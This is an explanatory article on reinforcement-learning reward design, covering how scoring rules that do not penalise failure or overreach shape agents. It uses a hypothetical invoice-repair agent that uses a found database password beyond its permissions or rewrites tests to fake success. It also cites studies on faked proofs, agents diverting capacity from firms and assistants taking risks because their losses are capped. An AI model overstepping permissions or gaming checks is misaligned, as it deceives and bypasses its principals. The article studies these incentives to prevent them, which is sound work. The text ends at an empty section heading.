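# Reward design for learned agents when failure or overreach does not reduce reward

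## What does it mean for reward not to fall after a failure?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called the agent, by scoring what it does in an environment. A scoring rule turns the agent's behaviour into a number, the reward, and training then makes high-reward behaviour more likely and low-reward behaviour less likely. Engineers train robots, game-playing programs and large language models this way.

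Reward design is the choice of a scoring rule. Many current rules treat bad results leniently. Some give no reward for a failure but don't subtract any either. Others reward progress and let the agent keep that reward after losing the progress, or give full reward for a success the agent achieved by unauthorised means. Whether such rules make agents reckless depends first on what it means for a failure not to reduce reward, because the phrase covers several different situations.

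### How reward changes an agent

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which gives each available action a probability in each situation. An episode is one run at a task, from start to finish. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training loop for language models. The loop samples responses to a prompt from the model, gives each a numerical score, and adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring responses more likely. It then repeats with the adjusted model. A further term in the objective usually keeps the model close to its starting version, so that its language does not degrade as training raises its score.

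*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the general vocabulary of reinforcement learning to language models. The policy is the model, an action is the choice of the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an episode is the complete response. The reward is typically zero at every step except the last, when the whole response receives a single score. That score may reflect whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was right or whether a piece of code passed its unit tests, or it may come from a second model trained on human preferences. It has to cover everything the agent did during the episode, which can include many turns of running commands and reading their results.

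The agent does not need to want the reward, or know that it exists, for this loop to work. A single reward also means little on its own. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes the method now common for language-model agents, in which the agent attempts the same task several times and the training process compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. The difference is the attempt's advantage, and its sign determines whether the behaviour becomes more or less likely.

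### Failure and overreach

Suppose a developer asks a software agent to fix a program that miscalculates a company's invoices. The agent may read and edit the program's source files and run its ten tests, all of which fail at the start. It may not touch the database that the program shares with other departments. While reading the files, the agent finds a password for that database.

The agent can now keep to its permissions and look for the fault in the source files. It can instead use the password to change the database so that the tests pass. Or it can stop and tell the developer that it has found no repair, which is a case of abstention, meaning declining to answer or act. The developer is the agent's principal, the person on whose behalf it works.

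A failure is an attempt that does not achieve the task, even if the agent obeyed every instruction. Overreach is acting outside what the principal authorised, whether or not the task succeeds, so an agent that delivers correct invoices may still have overreached. A failure is a result, so the agent can only make it more or less likely, whereas overreach lies in the action itself.

Counterfeit success is easy to confuse with both failure and overreach. The agent might rewrite the tests so that they pass while the invoices stay wrong. The scoring rule then records a failure as a success. Rewriting the tests is usually an overreach as well; Li and Shi list editing test files, along with destructive commands, among the forbidden actions in their bug-fixing example. Better tests would expose the counterfeit success but would not help in the password case, because the program really works there.

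### Five ways to score the same job

A reward schedule assigns a number to each result. The table below applies five schedules to the repair job. The three-level reward subtracts 1 for a wrong answer, and the path penalty subtracts 2 for using the password. The ratchet reward adds 0.1 the first time each test passes. In the two columns for failed attempts, the agent gets six tests to pass and then breaks them all with a later edit. In the last column, it stops before any test has passed.

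| Schedule | Repairs within permissions | Fails within permissions | Uses the database and succeeds | Uses the database and fails | Stops and reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1/0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| +1/−1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Three-level reward | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Outcome reward plus path penalty | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Ratchet reward | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

The +1/0 and +1/−1 schedules are pure outcome rewards, which depend only on whether the task ended in success. An honest report is not a success, so it earns the same reward as a botched repair. The three-level reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstention and a penalty for a wrong answer. It is the only one of the five schedules that scores the report above the failed attempt. A path penalty is a deduction for a specific forbidden action, whether or not the task succeeds. Only the schedule with a path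 penalty gives different rewards for the two ways of getting the invoices right. The ratchet reward adds reward for gains and never takes it away, so an agent that improves the program and then wrecks it earns more than one that stops at once and says so.

Published reward schedules are rarely this simple, though some come close. The task reward in *VH-GPO* (2026), a method for training language-model agents, is 10 for success and 0 for failure. One of its training environments, a simulated web shop, gives partial credit for purchases that meet some of the customer's requirements, but the training reward ignores that score and is 10 only when a purchase meets all of them.

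Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, train language-model agents on games and simulated tasks. The reward is +10 for success, −10 for failure and 0 for an episode that ends in neither, with 0.5 subtracted for an invalid action. These values resemble a three-level reward, but an undecided episode receives 0 even if the agent never declined to act.

A reward can also include penalties and still never fall below zero. Clay and colleagues built such a reward for a single competition problem. The right answer earns 1, a known near miss earns 0.6, and any other response earns partial credit for up to five steps of the derivation. A response loses 0.3 for going round in circles and 0.5 for leaving out the required answer box, but the total cannot go below zero. A response that completes the first four steps, worth 0.35 together, but omits the box already scores zero, so going round in circles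 as well does not lower its reward. Zero is the reward floor here, meaning that every outcome below a certain point scores the same, however bad it is. This is similar to limited liability in a contract, under which the agent never has to pay.

A reward can work like a ratchet, adding credit for new progress without removing it after a failure. In Bushuyeu, Chen and colleagues' *Fiatlux* (2026), a simulated humanoid robot has to climb a ladder to change a light bulb. It earns a climbing reward for each new maximum height in the episode, with a weight of 500 per metre gained. A fall that ends the episode subtracts a fixed 200, but the robot keeps the reward for the climb. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) applies a similar rule to language agents. A failed attempt earns credit for matching steps of a successful one, but only for steps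 beyond those already credited.

Rewarding an agent only for new progress stops it from earning reward twice for the same advance, but not every lenient progress reward has this protection. The reward in *Digital Twin Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2025) gives a vehicle a positive reward for each step forward and zero for each step back. Because the rule compares each position only with the previous one, the vehicle earns reward again when it repeats the same stretch. Collisions and leaving the course carry their own penalty.

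*APEX* (Wang, Leng and colleagues, 2026) uses "ratchet" in a second sense. Its "ratchet progress reward" also tracks the best point so far, but scores 0 for a step that beats it and −1 for any other step. The robot therefore never earns a positive reward that it could keep. Standing still and slipping back both score −1 per step, so the rule penalizes delay.

### Three meanings of "does not reduce reward"

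First, the phrase can mean that a failure brings no negative reward. This is true of +1/0 and false of +1/−1, and it is what most people notice when they look at a schedule. But both schedules rank the five results in the table in the same order, with both kinds of success on top and everything else tied below. Changing the reward for failure from 0 to −1 therefore gives the agent no new reason to prefer one result to another.

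The sign of the reward can also mislead in the other direction. In *MAGE*, the agent plays several episodes in a row, and the reward for each one is its score minus the score of the episode before. Leaving the smaller penalties aside, a failure right after a success gets a reward of −20, while a failure right after another failure gets 0. The second failure is no better than the first, and its reward is 0 only because the score did not change.

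The phrase can also mean that the agent keeps reward it has already received. This can happen within an episode or across several, whether the reward given at the failure is positive or negative. The Fiatlux robot receives a negative reward when it falls but keeps the reward it earned for climbing. The opposite design subtracts reward when the agent loses progress. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a task as a set of conditions, some of which depend on others, and rewards each step by the change in how much of the set currently holds. A shopping agent that switches from the right lotion to body wash loses credit for the product type and part of the credit for the size and scent, which depended on it; it keeps the credit for the price, which did not. Going back to the lotion restores what was lost. Most of the paper's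 configurations, however, cap the change that any one step can register at 0.3, so a mistake that destroys more than that is only partly penalized.

A penalty for cheating may not reduce an agent's reward if only its best submission counts. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train an agent to write programs together with a formal proof that each program meets a given specification. A complete, honest proof scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial one between 0 and 1. Altering the specification scores between −1 and 0, and faking the proof, by telling the checker to assume what should have been proved, scores −2 or less. But the agent may submit several times, and the episode keeps the best score. If it submits an honest partial proof worth 0.6 and then a fake, it still receives 0.6. The penalty for faking applies in full only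 when no other submission scored higher.

In the last sense, which matters most for learning, the bad choice scores no worse than its alternatives. Because probabilities add up to one, training can make one behaviour more likely only by making others less likely. When training compares choices, its effect depends on how they rank and how far apart they score, so a reward that looks like a punishment may still be the highest available. Suppose the path penalty for using the password were 0.5 instead of 2. The agent would be penalised every time it opened the database, but a successful overreach would still earn 0.5 in total, against 0 for an honest report. Training would therefore favour the overreach whenever the agent had found no permitted repair.

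Whether reward falls after a failure can depend on which alternative the failure is compared with. In the schedule of Ma and colleagues, an episode with no submission scores −1.5. They describe this as higher than the score for any dishonest attempt, but by their own numbers that is true of the faked proof and not of the altered specification, which scores −1 at worst. Altering the specification therefore scores better than submitting nothing but not better than an honest attempt, since even a program that fails to compile scores 0. The schedule discourages this tampering because the agent can always make an honest attempt. It would not do so if the agent could choose only between tampering and submitting nothing.

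The same comparison shows when it matters that reward is never taken back or cannot fall below a floor. Suppose the repair agent has six of its ten tests passing and is considering a risky edit that might fix the other four or break everything. Under the ratchet reward, it keeps 0.6 whether the edit fails or it leaves the program alone, so the edit can only increase its reward. If the schedule subtracted reward for tests that stopped passing, the agent could lose 0.6 by trying the same edit. With +1/0 the agent again has nothing to lose, because a program with six passing tests is still a failure and earns zero, as does an honest report. None of these totals is negative. What the agent learns about the edit depends on the difference in reward between trying it and leaving the program alone. What it learns about using the password depends on what the permitted repair and the honest report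 would have earned instead.

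## Is a failure scored zero still discouraged?

Most current training of language models still discourages a failure scored zero. It compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task, so the failure becomes less likely if some of the others scored higher. Scoring the failure −1 instead of 0 often makes no difference. The choice does matter in a few situations, and some training methods do not update on failures, whatever their score.

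### Comparing an attempt with its group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the standard form of this comparison. It scales each attempt's advantage by the spread of the group's rewards:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far the rewards typically lie from their mean. A larger advantage, positive or negative, gives a stronger push.

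Suppose the invoice-repair agent makes eight attempts and two succeed. Under the +1/0 schedule, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58.

If a success scores +1 and a failure −1, the mean is −0.5. Each success is then 1.5 above the mean and each failure 0.5 below it, twice as far as before, but the standard deviation has also doubled, to 0.866, so the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. *F-GRPO* (2026) lists both 0 and −1 as typical scores for a wrong answer, and under this formula the choice between them has no effect.

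The same holds for any schedule that adds a constant to every reward or multiplies every reward by a positive number. An added constant shifts the mean by the same amount, so it cancels when the mean is subtracted. A multiplier scales the distances from the mean and the standard deviation equally, so it cancels in the division. For example, a schedule of 10 for success and 0 for failure also gives +1.73 and −0.58.

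Some variants subtract the mean reward but don't divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean removes the constant but not the multiplier, so switching from +1/0 to +1/−1 doubles the reward's effect on each update. This is much like doubling the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model, but it also makes the term that keeps the model close to its starting version relatively weaker.

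Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, derive the advantages for any success rate p. A success gets √((1−p)/p) and a failure gets −√(p/(1−p)). For groups of eight this gives:

| Successes in the group | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
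| 8 | 0 | none |

Training therefore discourages rare failures more strongly than common ones. A lone failure on an easy task is discouraged seven times as strongly as each failure on a task that the agent solves once in eight tries. *Beyond Variance* (2026) uses this asymmetry in a training method that pairs a hard problem, where rare successes give a strong positive signal, with an easy one, where rare failures give a strong negative signal.

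### Groups in which every attempt fails

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group, whether the failures scored 0 or −1. The same is true if all eight succeed. Li and Shi point out that all-failure groups are common early in training on long tasks and all-success groups are common late in training, and that some methods discard both.

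An agent that never succeeds therefore cannot learn from a pure outcome reward. Clay and colleagues tried to teach several models to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding only the exact words. A model that produced it about 3.5% of the time at the start learned the task after a plateau of 40 training steps. Another, which started at about 0.5%, never learned it. In groups of eight attempts, a 3.5% success rate yields at least one success in about a quarter of groups, and a 0.5% rate in only about 4%. The two models also differed in size and generation, so the result doesn't establish an exact threshold. But a harsher score for failure would not have helped the weaker model, because it would have lowered every reward in an all-failure group equally.

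More attempts at a problem can help because a larger group is more likely to contain a success. The theory in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) supports spending extra attempts on problems with success rates near zero.

Training can also distinguish between failures. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does this for software-engineering agents by ranking failed attempts according to their behaviour, including in groups with no success. Agents trained this way solved 33.2% of test problems on average, slightly more than the 32.0% solved when the method ranked only successful attempts. Random extra rewards of the same size did not improve average accuracy, which suggests that the gain came from the ranking and not merely from breaking the tie between failed attempts. A path penalty also breaks the tie if some failed attempts took a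 forbidden action and others did not.

### Failures that score above the mean

Once failures receive different scores, some can score above the group mean, and training then makes them more likely. Under the ratchet reward, for example, the repair agent keeps 0.6 after passing six tests and then breaking them all. Suppose two attempts in a group of eight succeed and score 1, three fail in this way and score 0.6, and three stop at once and score 0. The mean is 0.475, so training reinforces the three attempts that scored 0.6, although they are no more useful to the developer than the ones that stopped.

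*CriticHack* (2026) examines this effect in training robots, which sometimes fail by acting on the wrong object. Robots trained with Robometer, a learned reward model, made this error 5.3 percentage points more often than robots rewarded for true task completion. The researchers then replaced Robometer with a verifier that gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.05, below the average of 0.12 for all attempts. Over six training runs, success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-object failures did not increase.

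Wrong-object failures scored 0.05 did not become more common in the six runs, so a failure doesn't need a negative reward to keep it from becoming more common. The theory in *CriticHack* predicted that such a score would make these failures rarer, but the runs don't establish that.

### Episodes of different lengths

Adding a constant to every reward is harmless if each episode contains a single reward. Many robots and game-playing agents, however, receive a reward at every step. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines the agent's objective in that case as the expected sum of rewards over all steps. Adding a constant c at each step changes the total by c times the number of steps. If every episode has the same length, every total changes equally and the agent's best behavior stays the same. If the agent can influence the length,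 a positive constant rewards it for lasting longer and a negative one for ending sooner.

Suppose the repair agent gets 1 for success, 0 for failure and an extra 0.05 per step. A successful repair that takes five steps scores 1.25, while a failed attempt that takes 40 steps scores 2. If the schedule subtracts 0.05 per step instead, a successful repair that takes 30 steps scores −0.5, while giving up after one step scores −0.05. A per-step bonus can therefore make slow failure the best choice, and a per-step penalty can make it better to give up.

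Discounting has a similar effect even when the only reward comes at the end. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less, for example by multiplying them by 0.99 for each step of delay. A failure scored −1 then counts as −0.90 after ten steps and −0.37 after a hundred, so an agent that is going to fail does better by stalling. A failure scored 0 counts as 0 whenever it comes, so it creates no incentive to stall.

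In its usual form, GRPO also discourages long failures less per token than short ones, under both +1/0 and +1/−1 rewards. It divides each response's contribution by the number of tokens, so a failed response with an advantage of −0.58 gets a push of −0.0058 on each token if it has 100 tokens, but −0.00058 if it has 1,000.

### A third option with a fixed score

The two schedules also have different effects when the agent can do something other than succeed or fail. Suppose the repair agent succeeds twice, fails four times and stops twice with an honest report. Under +1/0, a report scores the same as a failure, so both get an advantage of −0.58 and training discourages the honest report as much as the botched repair.

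If the score for failure is lowered to −1 and the report stays at 0, as in the three-level reward, the mean falls to −0.25. Each success then gets +1.51, each failure −0.90 and each report +0.30. The report is now encouraged instead of discouraged, though its own score hasn't changed. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because only the score for failure was lowered. Lowering all three scores by the same amount would have changed nothing.

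The effect is larger when the agent never succeeds. With six failures and two reports, the +1/0 reward gives every attempt an advantage of zero. The three-level reward gives each report an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, the same advantages that successes and failures had in the original group. On a task the agent can't yet do, the penalty therefore trains it to stop and report. Whether this is good depends on how sure an agent should be before it answers.

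### Learning from successes alone

Some methods never directly discourage failures. Decugis and colleagues list several, including one that replaces every negative advantage with zero. Another method on their list subtracts the group's median reward instead of its mean, so it ignores failures only on harder tasks. If successes score +1 and failures 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the median is 0, so each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets 0. If six succeed, the median is 1, so each success gets 0 and each failure gets −1. Scoring failures −1 would still give them an advantage of 0 in the harder group, because the median would also fall to −1.

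Failures may still become less likely when training ignores them, because strengthening successes takes probability away from everything else. A language model gives each option an internal score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The basic learning rule, REINFORCE, raises the logit of a rewarded choice and lowers the logits of all the others. Take an agent that succeeds with probability 0.25, and let training use the raw rewards without subtracting any mean:

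- With +1 for success and 0 for failure, only the successes cause updates. They make up a quarter of the attempts, and each raises the logit for success by 0.75, so the average push is 0.1875.
- With 0 for success and −1 for failure, only the failures cause updates. They make up three quarters of the attempts, and each raises the logit for success by 0.25, so the average push is again 0.1875.

On average, the agent learns the same thing either way. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) states the general rule that the baseline, the number subtracted from the reward, affects only the noise in the updates as long as the attempts come from the policy being trained. But real training uses small samples, where the choice of baseline has visible effects.

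### Experiments with successes only and failures only

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had one version of a language model learn only from its correct responses and another only from its wrong ones. The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is specialised in mathematics, and they trained it on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with eight responses per problem. They also tested a weighted version with a reward of +0.1 for a correct response and −1 for a wrong one.

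The table gives the percentage of test problems that a model solved at least once in 1 or 256 responses. A high figure for 256 responses means that the model can still find many different solutions. AIME 2025 is a set of math competition problems.

| Training | MATH, 1 response | MATH, 256 responses | AIME 2025, 1 response | AIME 2025, 256 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
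| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Weighted, +0.1/−1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

The model that never received reward for a correct answer did almost as well as the GRPO model on a single response and kept more variety in its responses. The model trained on successes alone improved on single responses but lost variety, and on MATH it did worse than the untrained model with four or more responses. The AIME figures for 256 responses deserve less weight because the set has only 30 problems, so a gap of 6.7 points is two problems. In a second model, Qwen3-4B, training on successes did not improve results, while training on failures raised single-response accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to GRPO's 93.9%.

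The two objectives are mathematically equivalent, because training on successes maximises the total probability of correct responses, training on failures minimises the total probability of wrong ones, and the two totals add up to one. The differences between the runs must therefore come from how training estimates the updates from only eight responses per problem and how it applies them.

The token-level analysis by Zhu and colleagues suggests how this happens. Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model picks the first. If the response is wrong, the logit of that token falls by an amount proportional to 0.25, and those of the other two rise in proportion to 0.15 and 0.10. The model shifts towards the alternatives that were already plausible under its own probabilities. If the response is right, the same changes occur with opposite signs, and the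 alternatives lose probability even if one of them would also have led to a correct answer. Over many updates, this narrows the model to the correct responses it happened to sample first.

Learning from failures alone depends on the model's remaining options being good, and Zhu and colleagues concentrated on Qwen models, which are already strong at mathematics. Performance also declined after hundreds of training steps on failures only, but not with the weighted version. The researchers had to switch off reward normalisation for the failure-only runs, because subtracting the mean leaves no signal when every reward in the batch is −1. Without a baseline, a group of eight failures produces an update if each is scored −1 but not if each is scored 0.

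Decugis and colleagues ran larger experiments, with a 7-billion- and a 32-billion-parameter model and 25,000 competitive programming problems, in which they kept the weight on successes fixed and raised or lowered the weight on failures. Lowering it rapidly made the models' responses less varied, in line with the earlier result. Raising it produced fast early progress, but reward later deteriorated and the models found fewer different solutions. The researchers attribute this to updates that kept changing the model in nearly the same direction, mostly in its final layer.

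Zhu and colleagues suggest trying failures-only training as a warm-up before ordinary reinforcement learning, whereas Decugis and colleagues recommend equal weights at first and more weight on failures late in training. The larger runs give the second schedule more support, because a method that adjusted the weights in this way reached its best single-response accuracy sooner than any fixed weighting tested. All of these experiments used single responses to mathematics and programming problems, so they provide little evidence about agents that act over many steps.

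The balance should also depend on how much the developer can trust the checker. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) considers checkers whose "fail" is reliable but whose "pass" is not, such as a small set of public tests for a program. Rewarding every pass then reinforces shortcuts that the checker missed, which is a reason to learn from failures alone. How much this helps depends on how many wrong responses the checker catches. Public tests for code caught 82–91% of them, but a language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems caught only 9–13%. In the second case, most wrong answers would go unpenalized and would even gain some of the probability taken from the few that the model caught.

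### Learning from an older policy's failures

Learning from successes and learning from failures are equivalent only if the attempts come from the current policy. In practice, they often come from an older version of it, because generating and scoring attempts is slow. Training on these older attempts is called off-policy, and in this case the baseline affects what the agent learns.

When training uses fresh attempts, a failure that has become rare hardly appears in the data, and training discourages it less and less. Data from an older policy still contain the failure, so training on them keeps making it less likely after the current model has stopped producing it. Arnal and colleagues proved for a simplified setting that the policy improves and keeps a range of responses if the baseline is below the older policy's average reward. If the baseline equals or exceeds that average, the policy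 typically collapses onto a single response.

They then trained Llama 8B, a general-purpose language model, on MATH with rewards of +1 and −1, replacing the policy that generated the attempts only once every 250 steps. All seven runs that used the group mean as the baseline collapsed, while seven runs with the baseline lowered by 0.1 remained stable. When two of eight attempts succeed, the lower baseline strengthens the push towards each success from +1.5 to +1.6 and weakens the push against each failure from −0.5 to −0.4.

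In an all-failure group, the same shift gives each failure an advantage of +0.1, so training slightly reinforces attempts that scored −1. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) explains the shift as added imitation of the older policy, which keeps the new one close to behaviour that the data cover. This makes training more stable, but the new policy also copies some of the older one's mistakes.

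*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports an outside test of Arnal and colleagues' method on seven mathematics benchmarks. The method averaged 48.4%, against 46.4% for GRPO. It did better than GRPO on four benchmarks and worse on the other three, which were all drawn from competitions.

### Which schedules without a penalty discourage failure

When success scores +1 and failure scores 0, training still discourages failure if it subtracts the group's mean reward and at least one attempt in the group succeeded. Scoring failure −1 instead changes nothing in that case, except that updates are larger in methods that don't divide by the group's standard deviation. Without a baseline, training on attempts sampled from the current model also makes failure less likely on average, but only by reinforcing successes, and with small samples the model can lose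 much of its variety.

Scoring failures zero does not discourage them on tasks the agent never solves, and it gives the agent no reason to prefer an honest report to a failed attempt. Penalizing failures does not discourage them on those tasks either, unless the agent sometimes stops instead, in which case the penalty teaches it to stop. Schedules with partial credit need a separate check, because training makes a failure more common if it scores above the group's average, even when every success scores higher.

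## When does a limit on losses make an agent take more risk?

A limit on losses can make an agent take more risk if a gamble could lose more than the limit. The agent then keeps all of a good result but bears only part of a bad one. A learning rule that reacts more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones can have a similar effect, even without a limit on losses.

### Why a floor favours gambles

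Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1 or toss a fair coin that gives 10 for heads and −10 for tails. The toss has an expected reward of 0, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes the 1. With a reward floor at −1, tails gives −1 instead of −10. This raises the expected reward of the toss to 4.5, so the agent tosses the coin.

In general:

expected reward with the floor = expected reward without it + average amount the floor cuts off

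The floor adds most to the options with the worst possible losses. A coin that pays 20 or −20 also averages 0, but with the floor at −1 it is worth 9.5. A reward with a floor is a convex function of the underlying result, because its graph is flat up to the floor and then rises. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function over an uncertain result is never lower than its value at the average result. A gamble is therefore worth at least as much as a sure result with the same average, and it is worth more if its average is above the floor but it can fall below. Keeping only the best of several attempts favours options with more variable results for the same reason.

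A floor changes the agent's choice only if the average loss it removes is greater than the average reward the agent gives up by gambling. With a floor of −9, the first coin is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent still takes the sure 1, even though tails would hit the floor. A floor of −10 or lower has no effect, because the coin never loses more than 10.

A cap on gains makes an agent take less risk. *Learning When Not to Learn* analyses an agent that can abstain for a reward of 0 or act for a reward that has an upper limit but no lower one. One bad action could wipe out the gains from any number of good ones. The paper's algorithm acts only within a trusted region, where the evidence so far has not shown that acting does harm. Under the paper's assumptions, the algorithm's average reward per round approaches that of the best policy, so its caution does not stop it from learning.

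The +1/0 schedule has only two rewards, so an agent trained on it maximises its chance of success. The schedule still limits the agent's losses, because a disaster scores the same as a harmless failure. Suppose the invoice-repair agent can choose between a careful edit, which works 30% of the time and otherwise does no damage, and a drastic rewrite, which works 40% of the time but wipes out the source files 10% of the time. The expected rewards are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent prefers the rewrite. Scoring every failure −1 would not change that preference. Scoring wiped files −5 and other failures 0 would lower the rewrite's expected reward to −0.1, and the agent would prefer the careful edit.

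### An agent that stops when its budget runs out

Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study a floor that moves with the agent's fortunes. Their model is a version of the survival bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain rewards until its resources run out. The agent has a budget that rises and falls with its rewards. When the budget reaches zero, the process stops and the agent collects nothing more. A loss can therefore take only what is left in the budget, so the agent receives a clipped reward:

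clipped reward = the larger of (true reward) and (−budget)

The value of an action then has two parts:

value = expected clipped reward now + expected value of continuing with the remaining budget

Ornia and colleagues call the first part the limited-liability term and the second the survival term. The limited-liability term encourages gambles because it leaves out any loss beyond the budget, while the survival term encourages caution because an agent that runs out of budget loses all its future rewards.

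In their main example, an AI assistant answers a person with limited patience. The budget is the person's accumulated satisfaction, and the person ends the conversation when it runs out. A satisfied reaction is worth 10, a neutral one 1, a dissatisfied one −20 and a very dissatisfied one −100. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extreme, deeply detailed one. The last column of the table is for a budget of 10 with one round left.

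| Action | Possible reactions | True expected reward | Expected clipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Always neutral | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | 9 |

With a budget of 10, the assistant loses 10 whether a reaction is worth −20 or −100. The extreme answer produces a bad reaction half as often as the moderate one, so the assistant now picks it, even though the moderate answer has the higher true expected reward.

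A larger budget makes the assistant bear more of the loss. With one round left, the extreme answer is worth more until the budget reaches 50, where both answers are worth 7. Above 50 the assistant prefers the moderate answer, even though a very dissatisfied reaction would still exhaust any budget below 100. Ornia and colleagues prove that, for any number of remaining rounds, an agent with a large enough budget chooses the action with the highest true expected reward, because the floor is too far away to affect its choice.

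### Why more remaining rounds can make the agent cautious

Another of their examples uses the coin from above. The agent starts with a budget of 1. In each round, it can take a sure 1 or toss the coin for 10 or −10. The table gives the agent's expected total reward for each first move, assuming it plays optimally afterwards.

| Rounds left | Takes the sure 1 first | Tosses first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 |
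| 3 | 5.5 | 5.875 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 |

With one round left, an agent that loses the toss loses only 1. With ten rounds left, it also loses the nine remaining rounds, each worth at least 1. If it tosses first and then takes the sure 1 in each remaining round, it gets 19 half the time and −1 the other half. That averages 9, less than the 10 it would get by taking the sure 1 every time. With three rounds left, tossing first is only slightly better than taking the sure 1, partly because an agent that takes the sure 1 first can still toss later.

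The assistant becomes cautious only when the conversation is much longer. A moderate answer is safe only if the budget is above 20. Starting from 10, the assistant can reach that level by asking for more detail eleven times, earning 1 a round instead of a possible 7. A single extreme answer raises the budget almost as far in one round, but carries a 5% risk of losing the rest of the conversation. If we compare the two routes, asking becomes the better choice when the conversation lasts more than about 180 rounds. In simulations by Ornia and colleagues, the assistant stopped choosing the risky answer at a conversation length between 100 and 200 rounds.

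The agent's caution can also be a problem for its principal. An assistant that keeps asking for more detail protects its budget but gives the person little of value. Ornia and colleagues compared the agent's total clipped reward with the total it would expect from taking the best action every round with no budget limit. With a low budget, the agent earned more than this benchmark over short horizons, because it did not bear its full losses, and less over long ones, because it chose safer actions. A randomly generated problem with ten actions produced the same pattern. In the coin game, caution did not reduce the agent's expected reward because the safe option was also the best one on average.

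All of these simulations compute the best strategy for an agent that knows the odds exactly. Ornia and colleagues also described the coin game to five language models. With ten rounds, every model took the sure reward. With three rounds, the two models without extended reasoning took the sure reward again. The three reasoning models tossed when prompted to compute for as long as they needed, but took the sure reward when prompted to answer quickly. The researchers present this as an illustration, not as statistical evidence, and the written reasoning supports that caution. For ten rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro subtracted the full loss of 10 and valued the toss at 4.5 instead of 9. It reached the right answer without applying the limit on losses, which it had used correctly for three rounds.

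### Why a larger penalty may not help

Ornia and colleagues assume that the principal may bear losses that the agent avoids. A very disruptive answer can leave the user worse off than if the conversation had never happened, while the assistant loses only its remaining budget. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models a similar gap in an economy where AI agents divert capacity from the firms that deploy them, which raises the risk of an economy-wide loss. That risk encourages further diversion only if the agents' reward is less exposed to the loss than the firms' income. If the loss would reduce both by the same proportion, the risk no longer has this effect, although the agents may still divert capacity for other reasons.

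Penalising the bad result more heavily doesn't work if the loss already exceeds the budget, because an assistant with 10 left loses 10 whether the reaction scores −100 or −1,000. Ornia and colleagues propose rewarding an alternative action instead. Their proof requires that the alternative share no possible results with the action the principal wants to prevent. Asking for more detail meets this condition, since it always produces a neutral reaction and the extreme answer never does. In the last round, with a budget of 10, a bonus of more than 8 for neutral reactions makes asking the best choice.

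The moderate answer does not meet the condition, because the extreme answer can also produce a satisfied reaction. A bonus for satisfied reactions would help the extreme answer more, since it satisfies the user 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the moderate answer. If asking were not an option, the principal could not count on bonuses to rule out the extreme answer.

These results assume that the principal can reward only outcomes. If the principal can also see which action the agent took, it can use a path penalty. Subtracting 2 for every extreme answer lowers the reward for a satisfied reaction from 10 to 8. The extreme answer's expected clipped reward then falls from 9 to 7.1, below the moderate answer's 8. The penalty works because it lowers the reward in the 95% of cases where the floor does not apply.

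The principal can also make the agent plan further ahead, so that it loses more future reward if it runs out of budget. Ornia and colleagues estimate that the number of extra rounds needed is inversely proportional to how much the safer action improves the chance of survival. An action that improves it by 1 percentage point therefore needs about five times as many extra rounds as one that improves it by 5. But a longer horizon can make the agent too cautious again, like an assistant that only asks questions.

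### When the safe option also ends in failure

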